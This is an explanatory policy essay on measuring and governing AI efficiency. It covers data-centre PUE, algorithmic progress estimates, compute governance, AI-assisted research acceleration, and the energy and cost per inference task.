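# Governing the Efficiency of AI: Compute, Data and Inference as Objects of Policy

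## What does efficiency mean in AI, and what would it mean to govern it?

Efficiency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the amount of useful result that a developer or operator gets from a given input of computation, electricity, money or data. It has risen quickly for more than a decade. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than 1,000 dollars in 2017 and about 5 dollars in 2021. Chip designers and AI researchers brought about that fall, mostly for commercial and scientific reasons. Governing efficiency would mean deliberately changing its pace or direction, for instance to save electricity and water or to make powerful systems less dangerous.

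### Training, inference and compute

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In *training*, computers process examples (the *training data*, often text and images from the internet) and gradually adjust the weights until the model does well on some measure, such as predicting the next word of a sentence. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to compute an output from an input, such as a question. A single training run needs far more computation than a single answer, but popular models give so many answers that inference uses more computation overall. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites company estimates that inference accounted for 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and for 90% of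 the workload at Amazon's cloud business.

*Compute* means the computation that goes into either activity. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 (no longer in force) required developers to notify the government above that amount. Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, all of which depend on human talent. "Algorithm" here covers both the model's design and its training procedure.

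### Four layers

Every measure of efficiency is a ratio of a result to a resource. People use the word for several different ratios, which causes a lot of confusion. It helps to separate the efficiency of the building, the chip, the algorithm and the data.

A data centre, the building, spends electricity on its computers and also on cooling and power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) captures the overhead:

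PUE = total energy of the data centre ÷ energy of its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.5 means that a facility uses half a unit of energy on overhead for every unit it uses on computing, and the value cannot fall below 1. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the industry average at 1.52, or 1.36 when weighted toward larger facilities, and operators routinely report 1.3 or lower for new large sites. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, note that the largest operators have levelled off around 1.1. Lowering PUE could therefore still save energy in old and small facilities, but very little in the buildings that house most frontier AI.

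PUE can also mislead. Suppose the computers in a building use 100 units of energy and the overhead is 20, for a PUE of 1.2. If the operator installs machines that do the same work with 50 units and the overhead falls to 15, PUE worsens to 1.3, although the building now uses 65 units instead of 120. Operators can often lower PUE by using more water for on-site cooling, as *reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* points out in its comparison of the twenty largest operators.

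Chip efficiency is usually measured in FLOP per joule of energy or in FLOP per dollar, which is called hardware price performance. Manufacturers quote peak figures, but a chip in use often does less, since it may have to wait for data from memory. For that reason, according to EE World Online's *How to calculate efficiency across the AI power chain*, the industry increasingly prefers to count tokens per watt when it runs models. (Tokens are the fragments of text, image or sound that a model reads and writes.) But tokens per watt also depends on the model, because a smaller one produces more tokens on the same hardware.

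Algorithmic efficiency is performance per FLOP. In Pilz and colleagues' framework, an investment *i* buys *b* = *H*(*i*) operations, where *H* is hardware price performance. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = *A*(*b*), where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)). An improvement in either function alone gives the developer a better model for the same money. Performance here means a hard metric, such as the error on a test set. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world. Capabilities may appear abruptly while the metric improves gradually, so a regulator cannot infer dangerous ones directly from an efficiency curve.

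Data efficiency is performance per unit of training data. The equations above make the large assumption that there is enough data. Developers can also trade one input for the other, since training on the same examples several times uses more compute but less data. Wiesner and colleagues describe a stronger version of this trade in reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. These models learn partly by trial and reward, so they generate much of their own training material. This reduces the need for outside data but takes more computation, and can use a great deal of electricity.

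### One request, followed through the layers

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the energy Google's Gemini assistant uses to answer a question. A host computer with ordinary processors and memory receives the question. Accelerators, which are specialised AI chips, process it and then generate the answer token by token. Other machines stand idle in case traffic jumps or something fails, and the building cools all the equipment. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours: 0.14 for the accelerators, 0.06 for the host's processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines and 0.02 for the building's overhead.

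The energy saved per prompt depends on which layer improves. A data centre with a PUE of exactly 1 would save the 0.02 watt-hours of overhead, or about 8% of the total. Accelerators that did the same work with half the energy would save roughly a third of the total, because overhead would shrink too, while the host and idle machines would use as much as before. An algorithm that halved the FLOP per answer might save as much as the better chips, or less if the chips then spent more of their time waiting for memory. A method that let the model learn from half the data would save no energy per prompt, because training ends before the prompt arrives. Elsworth and colleagues calculate water use (0.26 millilitres per prompt) from the machines' energy without the overhead, so a better PUE does not change that figure unless the operator achieves it with extra cooling water, which raises the figure.

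The change over time is similarly lopsided. Google reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in twelve months, with a factor of 23 from model improvements and 1.4 from fuller use of the machines. Together these make a factor of about 32, leaving almost nothing for the building or anything else. The figures come from the company's own telemetry and exclude training. To find the median, Elsworth and colleagues rank Google's models by energy per prompt and take the one that serves the middle prompt. If Google sends ordinary questions to a smaller model, the figure drops, however much energy the long and difficult requests consume. The figures also leave out the training of the larger "teacher" models used to train smaller ones such as Gemini Flash.

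### Efficiency, total use and sufficiency

Total electricity use is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks, and efficiency concerns only the first of these. Between 2010 and 2018, according to figures that Wiesner and colleagues cite, computation in the world's data centres grew by 550% and their electricity use by about 6%, so efficiency nearly kept pace with demand. It no longer does, although the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused ones used 50% more.

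A tenfold fall in energy per task and a 50% rise in total energy use would imply fifteen times as many tasks only if AI-focused centres did nothing but run the same kinds of task as before. They also train models, and the tasks have changed. The major providers reported that their active users roughly tripled over the year, and the IEA estimates that video generation, reasoning and agentic work (in which a model carries out a chain of actions on its own) use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Some of the extra use may have happened only because efficiency lowered its price, which economists call the rebound effect.

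*Sufficiency* addresses the other factor, the amount that people do. Sufficiency strategies reduce resource use by lowering production and consumption. *The Environmental Costs of Surveillance Capitalism* (2026) takes up the work of Santarius and colleagues, who apply the term to hardware, software, users and the wider economy. In practice, sufficiency might mean keeping devices for longer, or offering slower, lower-compute modes, which *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) wants regulators to require in digital services. Wiesner and colleagues go further and discuss caps on the energy available to data centres and "compute budgets" for institutions and even individuals.

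A cap limits the total if someone enforces it and the work does not move abroad, but deciding where to set it is hard. An abstract on climate research in *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026) notes that questions about efficiency have measurable answers, whereas how much computation is enough is a judgement, shaped by the compute that researchers happen to have. Wiesner and colleagues make such judgements for society at large, naming holiday planning and entertainment among the uses of reasoning models that policy might restrict, though many people would dispute that list.

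### What a government might want

Governments have several reasons to care about AI efficiency, and these reasons favour different policies. One is to limit the electricity and water that data centres use, or at least the effect on other people's bills. Another is to widen access to computing. The United States and Britain already fund national computing resources for academics and others outside the large technology companies. A third is to reduce the risk that a powerful model helps somebody break into computer networks or design a pathogen, or pursues goals its developers never intended.

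Policy can try to speed up efficiency gains, by funding research into leaner methods or setting standards for buildings, or slow them down, by restricting chips or delaying the spread of new training methods. Faster gains are plainly better for access. They reduce the electricity needed for each task, but may or may not reduce total use. Their effect on risk is disputed. Efficiency gains let more actors reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and let each actor reach a higher level with the same resources (the performance effect). Both effects can bring dangerous capabilities sooner, though the same gains also give defenders better tools.

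How much these aims conflict depends on the layer. Cutting a data center's PUE from 1.5 to 1.1 saves about 27% of its electricity for the same computing, and does little to make a dangerous model easier to train. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the FLOP saves roughly 90% of the energy of a training run, but it also lets someone with a tenth of the budget train an equally capable model. Subsidizing such algorithms to save energy therefore also subsidizes wider access to those capabilities.

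### Why compute is easier to govern than algorithms

Most of the policy literature on steering AI through its inputs concentrates on compute. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons. More compute has reliably produced more capable models, so whoever influences compute influences what developers can build. And compute has four properties that make control feasible, on which they rate it against the other inputs and against the finished model:

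| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons for them are fairly concrete. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of the leading chips of 2023 drew more than 25 megawatts; companies have since announced sites of several gigawatts, and the IEA tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite. Satellite images do not show what the machines are computing, so a government needs the operator to report that. Whoever holds a chip can also cut off a user, and a chip in use by one customer is unavailable to others. Officials can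 count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Finally, the supply depends on very few firms. As of early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design.

A published algorithm is hard to control, because anyone can copy it at no cost and one person's use takes nothing from anybody else. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. This is a problem for governing efficiency, because algorithms are where Google found most of its savings and where the environmental and safety aims conflict most. Governments can influence algorithms indirectly, through the compute that researchers need for experiments. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung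 and colleagues) mentions one such idea, in which a government or an alliance of governments could buy a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to adjust the overall pace of AI progress. This would slow the development of efficient and wasteful methods alike.

Efficiency also makes compute less useful as a means of control. As a given capability takes less compute, its development becomes harder to detect and harder to prevent by restricting access to chips. Heim and colleagues think the extent of the problem depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will probably still come from a few actors with enormous clusters, which a government can monitor. But if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, more actors can reach that level every year. Some specialised models never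 needed a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required.

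## How fast is training becoming more efficient, and why do the estimates differ?

How long a limit on training compute stays effective depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates of that decline range from a factor of about 2 to about 60 a year. Some of the difference is statistical noise, but researchers have also measured different things under the same name, and recent experiments cast doubt on whether a single rate exists.

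### The compute-equivalent gain

The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an older one. If the older method takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one takes 2.5 × 10²³, the gain is 4. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a stricter definition that lets the factor change with scale. For an old algorithm *A* and a new one *A′*, the gain is a function *f* such that

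*A* with compute *C* performs as well as *A′* with compute *C* ÷ *f*(*C*)

A figure like 4 is the value of *f* at one value of *C*. "Algorithm" here means everything about a training run except the amount of compute, including how that compute is split between a larger model and more data. *f* is undefined at some levels of performance because one of the two methods levels off before reaching them.

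Gundlach and colleagues' own results make a good worked example. They trained two kinds of language model on web text. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design before 2017, reads a text in order and carries a running memory along. The Transformer, which replaced it, relates each token directly to all the earlier ones in the passage. The researchers scored both by their *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss fell with compute along these curves:

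LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷

Transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³

To find the gain, set the LSTM's loss at *C* equal to the Transformer's loss at *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) and solve for *f*:

*f*(*C*) ≈ *C*⁰·²⁸ ÷ 4,200

The exponent 0.28 is 1 − 0.067/0.093. The gain is about 7 when the LSTM uses 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 14 when it uses 10¹⁷. If the two curves had the same exponent, *C* would cancel out and the gain would be the same at every scale, which is what most people assume when they estimate a yearly rate of progress.

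### The yearly estimates

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, collects the main estimates. The best known comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and others. It covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and can teach the model to obey instructions or reason step by step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, uses newer models and its own capability score, built from 38 tests. The highest figures appear in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

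| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | 3× | 1.5 to 64× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1 to 50× | Models at the frontier of capability |
| Ho and colleagues, second measure | 9× | 3 to 40× | Models with the most efficient methods |
| MIRI | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted mean) | 2 to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |
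| Epoch AI | 10× | 2 to 50× | Ho's overall guess for all training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | See below | Reconstruction from experiments, 2012–2023 |

The estimates in all but the last row are observational. Researchers take models that companies have released, look up or guess how much compute went into each, and fit a trend. Companies have published little about training compute since 2024, so there are few good data points.

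The 2024 paper also assumed that every developer at a given date had equally good methods, which is false. Developers with the most compute often have the best methods too, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two statistically. Ho reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than Ho's paper found, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

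In the 2025 paper Ho and colleagues tried to get around this problem. They assumed that a model's capability score *s* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

*s* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* the quality of the method. To isolate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since models of one generation share their data and training procedure. On average, *k* was 0.168. They then tracked *b* among the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year of that improvement through compute alone, a developer would need exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

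The weak point is *k*, which comes from only four models in each generation. The second generation alone implies 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20×. Ho and colleagues do not know why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much and are suspicious of it, but they found no good reason to leave it out.

MIRI used a simpler method. For each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, it drew a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The slopes range from 2× to 30,000× a year. The 30,000× figure comes from six models released within seven months, and it raises the weighted mean, whose weights MIRI chose by judgement. Three score levels have data from March 2023 to the summer of 2025, with six to eight models each, and they give estimates between 9× and 16× a year. I would trust these more than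 the 60× in the analysis's title.

MIRI also measured something different from the other estimates. It measured *catch-up* progress, which is the fall in compute needed to repeat what somebody has already done. Progress at the frontier is how much better methods help a developer who is trying to do something new. Catching up is usually easier because the follower knows that the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can use the leader's model as a teacher. This last technique, distillation, can greatly reduce training compute. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed as its teacher.

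Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 6× estimate, objected to the higher figures, arguing that developers increasingly tailor models to the benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data, and that newer models often reason at length, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference. He also suspected that two unusually inefficient training runs, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. MIRI's analyst removed them, which lowered the weighted mean from 57× to 44× but left the median at 16×, and Shah withdrew that objection. He agrees that 3× is too low for catch-up progress.

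For a regulator who wants to know how soon others can reproduce today's best model, a reasonable working guess is that the training compute required falls by something like 10× a year; 3× is probably too low. The source of such a fall is less clear. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' algorithms do not look that different.

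One explanation is better data. Developers have moved from raw web text to carefully filtered, often machine-written material aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. The other explanation, which Gundlach and colleagues tested, is that a few inventions become more valuable as training runs grow.

### Retraining old models

Gundlach and colleagues retrained models with old and new methods and compared the results. They began with ablations, in which they put one older component back into a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most components made little difference. Normalization keeps the network's internal values in a stable range, and moving it from after each layer's main operation to before that operation cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer procedure for adjusting the weights cut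 it by a factor of 1.67, a better way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the non-linear operation inside each layer) by 1.17. Different learning-rate schedules saved less than 5%.

If the gains were independent, multiplying them together with the gain from switching from LSTM to Transformer would give a total of 21.7×. The researchers measured a gain of only 7.9× when they compared the full modern Transformer with the LSTM. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the Model T because the rest of the car was built around a different engine. Multiplying the savings claimed for separate techniques will therefore tend to overestimate the total. The size of the overestimate depends on how the total is measured. The 7.9× comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs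 give 5.9×. For the changes made to the Transformer since 2017, multiplication predicts 3.55×, the fitted curves give 1.33×, and individual runs give 2.7×, which is much closer to the prediction.

The researchers then tested whether the gains change with scale by training Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the model's weights) and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The modern Transformer and one with 2017-style components improved at almost the same rate as compute grew, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, so the later refinements save about the same fraction of compute at any size. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much at 2.5. These numbers fit the formula above, since going from the first loss to the second takes the LSTM about 100 times more compute, and 100⁰·²⁸ is about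 3.6, close to the ratio of 29 to 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent change by calculation, without new training runs. A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a bigger model and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that size and data should grow about equally. The two recipes perform almost alike at the small scales Kaplan's group tested, but the difference grows with the compute budget. Using Gundlach and colleagues' formula, I calculate that the Chinchilla recipe gives a saving of 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7× at 10²³.

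They then extended all of this to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they assign to a notable model of 2023:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The 2.6 includes a factor of 2, taken from other studies, for models that activate only some of their parts for each token. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On that scale, the first change accounts for 72% of the reconstructed progress and the second for 16%, so together they explain 88%. The 2024 paper estimated total progress at about 22,000×, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. That gap might come from better data, from many small improvements that nobody tested, or from errors in the extrapolation.

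All the final experiments ran in three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. The largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, and the estimate extrapolates from there to a 2023 budget some 65,000 times larger. Over that range, a small error in an exponent changes the result greatly. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves stay fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be anything from 485× to 35,860×. The two big changes still account for most of the progress in each of these cases.

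The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design and found that one layer worked better than two, but they concede that better settings might narrow the gap. However, their curves imply a 77× gain from the switch to Transformers at 2017 levels of compute, which is close to the 60× estimated in the 2024 paper using an entirely different method.

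Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the experiments as conclusive evidence that progress has favoured large scales. Ho is more cautious. He calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that models kept improving in the year before his essay though training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does. I think the experiments show that gains *can* depend on scale. The 88% figure has much weaker support, because it describes models the researchers didn't train and leaves out data altogether.

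### What this means for policy

If most of the gain came from a few inventions whose benefits grow with scale, then developers achieved much of it by using more compute, which for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Anything that stopped that growth, such as a shortage of power or chips or a new law, would also slow efficiency gains. That would help a government that wants to slow the most capable systems, but a government that capped electricity could rely less on better algorithms to make up for the cap.

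New methods would also become harder to discover. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A public programme that tests ideas only on small models might therefore throw away the best ones.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing, and would look for other methods if it stopped growing. Academic laboratories, which never had much compute, already look for such methods to some extent. One of Cunningham and colleagues' figures seems to support them. The time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year, faster than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the frontier.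 The comparison is loose, because training time can fall through better use of the chips even when the number of FLOP does not. Still, the figure suggests that a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress rather than end it.

Scale also affects who benefits from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved efficiency only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP in the period they studied, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years. At the frontier, the estimated gain from methods is in the thousands. If these estimates are right, a university group that trains small models has gained far less than it would have at the headline rates, and public money for better algorithms may help the largest companies most, even if anyone can use the results for free.

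Small developers will not necessarily stay behind. A developer reproducing last year's frontier model benefits from the large efficiency gain at that model's scale, and can often distil the model as well. A later section covers the dangers this creates.

The measured rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. The same models are always 2× as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. A developer could therefore report rapid yearly progress against an old method without having improved its own method since last year, which matters for any law that sets a target as a percentage.

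An official rate would also have to specify which compute counts. The usual estimates count only the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments. If a company doubled the number of experiments and then halved the compute of its final run, it might use more electricity overall.

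### AI systems that improve training

AI systems now do part of the research that makes training more efficient. If better models find better methods, and better methods produce better models, progress might speed up without any additional people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration* and work out when it would happen. In their model it requires that

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

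They use 1 for the return to research, because methods have improved about threefold a year while research staff and experimental compute also roughly tripled. They use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, which is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when its training compute rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The index combines benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. With these values, the condition holds if one more point on the index makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8.

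Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% for each point that a model's score rises. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas evidence from early 2025, when the model scored 16 points lower, showed no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. The real effect is probably smaller, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure "very likely to be an overestimate". They conclude that AI-assisted research does not yet sustain its own acceleration, though its contribution appears to be growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

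This conclusion is uncertain because the return of 1 depends on the 2024 estimate of 3× a year. If methods improve 6× a year and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 9%, which matches the estimated value. At 10× a year it falls to about 7%, and the condition would already hold. At Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1×, it rises to about 23%. Research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. If gains depend on scale, the calculation also overstates what better methods can do with a fixed amount of compute. I would not use the 15% threshold to trigger a policy.

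Direct tests suggest that AI agents' progress on training efficiency slows fairly soon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, whereas spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

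Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as in making a finished model cheaper to run. Some of these gains are limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. New architectures are much more expensive to check, and one of them produced the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

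## What counts as efficient when a model is being used?

Efficiency in use has no single measure comparable to the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers use four units: energy per token, energy per request, energy per completed task and price per completed task. A change that improves one of them can make another worse, so any rule about efficient inference has to specify which unit it uses.

### From tokens to tasks

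Engineers usually report energy per token. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours for each token a model writes, depending on the model's size, which is roughly 0.4 to 7 joules. A request is one message to the model and its reply, so its energy also depends on how much the model writes. A task is whatever the user wanted done, such as fixing a bug in a program. It may take many requests, and the model may fail. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, accounts for failure by dividing by accuracy:

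energy per correct answer = energy per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The price per correct answer follows the same formula, with dollars per token in place of energy.

Suppose a company replaces an older model with a reasoning model that uses half the energy per token but writes ten times as many tokens, because it works through each problem before answering. For simplicity, each attempt at a task in this example takes one request.

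| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | 2 joules | 1 joule |
| Tokens per request | 500 | 5,000 |
| Energy per request | 1,000 joules | 5,000 joules |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 90% | 90% |
| Energy per completed task | about 1,100 joules | about 5,600 joules |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Price per completed task | about 0.6 cents | about 2.8 cents |

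The newer model uses half as much energy per token as the older one but five times as much per task, because it uses more tokens. If the older model solved only 15% of the problems, it would use about 6,700 joules per correct answer, more than the newer one. The newer model uses less energy per correct answer only if its success rate is more than five times the older model's.

Dividing by the success rate assumes that failures are random, so another attempt might succeed. If a model fails on the same questions every time, repeating them will not complete those tasks. The formula also leaves out the work of noticing that an answer is wrong.

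Ten times as many tokens can take more than ten times the computation. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual approximation:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × attention width × length of the text so far

The second term is the computation needed to relate each new token to the earlier ones. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 100 layers and an attention width of 10,000, the first term is 200 billion FLOP. The second is only 2 billion after 1,000 tokens, but it reaches 200 billion after 100,000 tokens, at which point each new token takes twice as much computation as the first ones did.

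Tokens also differ greatly in price within a single task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill of a coding agent, a model that reads files, edits them and runs tests in a long series of steps. With thinking effort set low, 90% of the agent's tokens were *cached input*, text the model had processed at an earlier step, but these accounted for only 27% of the bill. The tokens it wrote were under 4% of the total and 54% of the bill, so a written token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one. An agent that rereads earlier text more often will therefore have a lower average cost per token even as its total cost rises.

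The same experiments show why the success rate matters. On one of the five tasks, an agent that received only the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Low effort therefore cost less per solved bug only if each attempt cost less than about half as much as a high-effort attempt. On three other tasks, the agent nearly always succeeded at every effort setting, so more thinking could hardly raise the success rate.

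### How operators save computation

*Quantisation* stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The number of operations stays the same, so a FLOP count doesn't reflect the saving, but each operation is simpler and the chip fetches much less data from memory. For *sparse* models, such as the mixture-of-experts models described earlier, the formula above includes only the active parameters.

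Sparsity seems to help most in capable models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the retraining experiments in the previous section, compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Sparse models were usually the cheapest way to reach high scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while ordinary models were cheaper at low scores. Sparse models also tend to be newer and may have better training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

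*Caching* saves intermediate results for text that the model has already read. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) used prices from May 2026, when a cached input token cost a tenth of the regular rate. *Distillation* also saves inference compute, because the small model needs less compute than its teacher, and *routing* sends easy requests to the small model and hard ones to the large model. These two methods reduce energy per request, but they reduce energy per completed task only if the small model succeeds often enough. When a router sends a hard request to the small model and it fails, the user pays for the failed attempt and then for a second one.

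Operators can also serve many users in one *batch*, so each read of the weights from memory contributes to many answers. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model generate them one by one.

FLOP are a poor measure of how much inference a chip can do, because inference depends so much on memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that takes memory and communication between chips into account. On that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who tracked only FLOP would have missed much of that growth.

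### What Google measured, and what it left out

Google's August 2025 figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini text prompt measures energy per request. Elsworth and colleagues took readings from the power supplies of the machines assigned to each model and multiplied power by time. They included the smaller models that rank, classify and route prompts, as well as the machines and building overhead described earlier.

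Google left out the internet connection between the user and its data centres, the user's own phone or computer, data storage and all training. It judged networking inside the data centre to be negligible for a text prompt. These choices are defensible for a company that wants to measure what it controls, but they make the figure unsuitable as the full footprint of a prompt.

The boundary makes a large difference. When Elsworth and colleagues applied the narrower boundary common in earlier research, which mostly covers active accelerators, the same prompt came to 0.10 watt-hours. Methods vary even more between research groups. Two benchmarks of the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 and 0.28 watt-hours per prompt. Batching is one source of such gaps, since some benchmarks process one request at a time to make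 models comparable, which no large commercial service would do.

Outside estimates of the energy used by a typical chatbot request have ranged from about 0.3 watt-hours (Epoch AI, 2025) to 3 watt-hours (Alex de Vries, 2023). In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours but did not explain what the figure covered. That is close to Google's figure, but Altman's is an average and Google's is a median, and they have different boundaries, so the match could be a coincidence.

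Google claims that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in a year. The comparison doesn't hold the difficulty of the questions or the quality of the answers constant, so it could understate progress if answers improved, or overstate it if Google changed how it routes prompts to different models. Google also reports a 44-fold fall in carbon emissions per median prompt, but that includes the effect of buying clean electricity, which doesn't improve efficiency.

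A median is also the wrong number for calculating total use. If 90 of every 100 requests use 0.24 watt-hours each and the other 10 are agent runs that use 24 each, the median is 0.24 but the mean is about 2.6. A government that multiplied the median by the number of requests would estimate less than a tenth of the electricity actually used.

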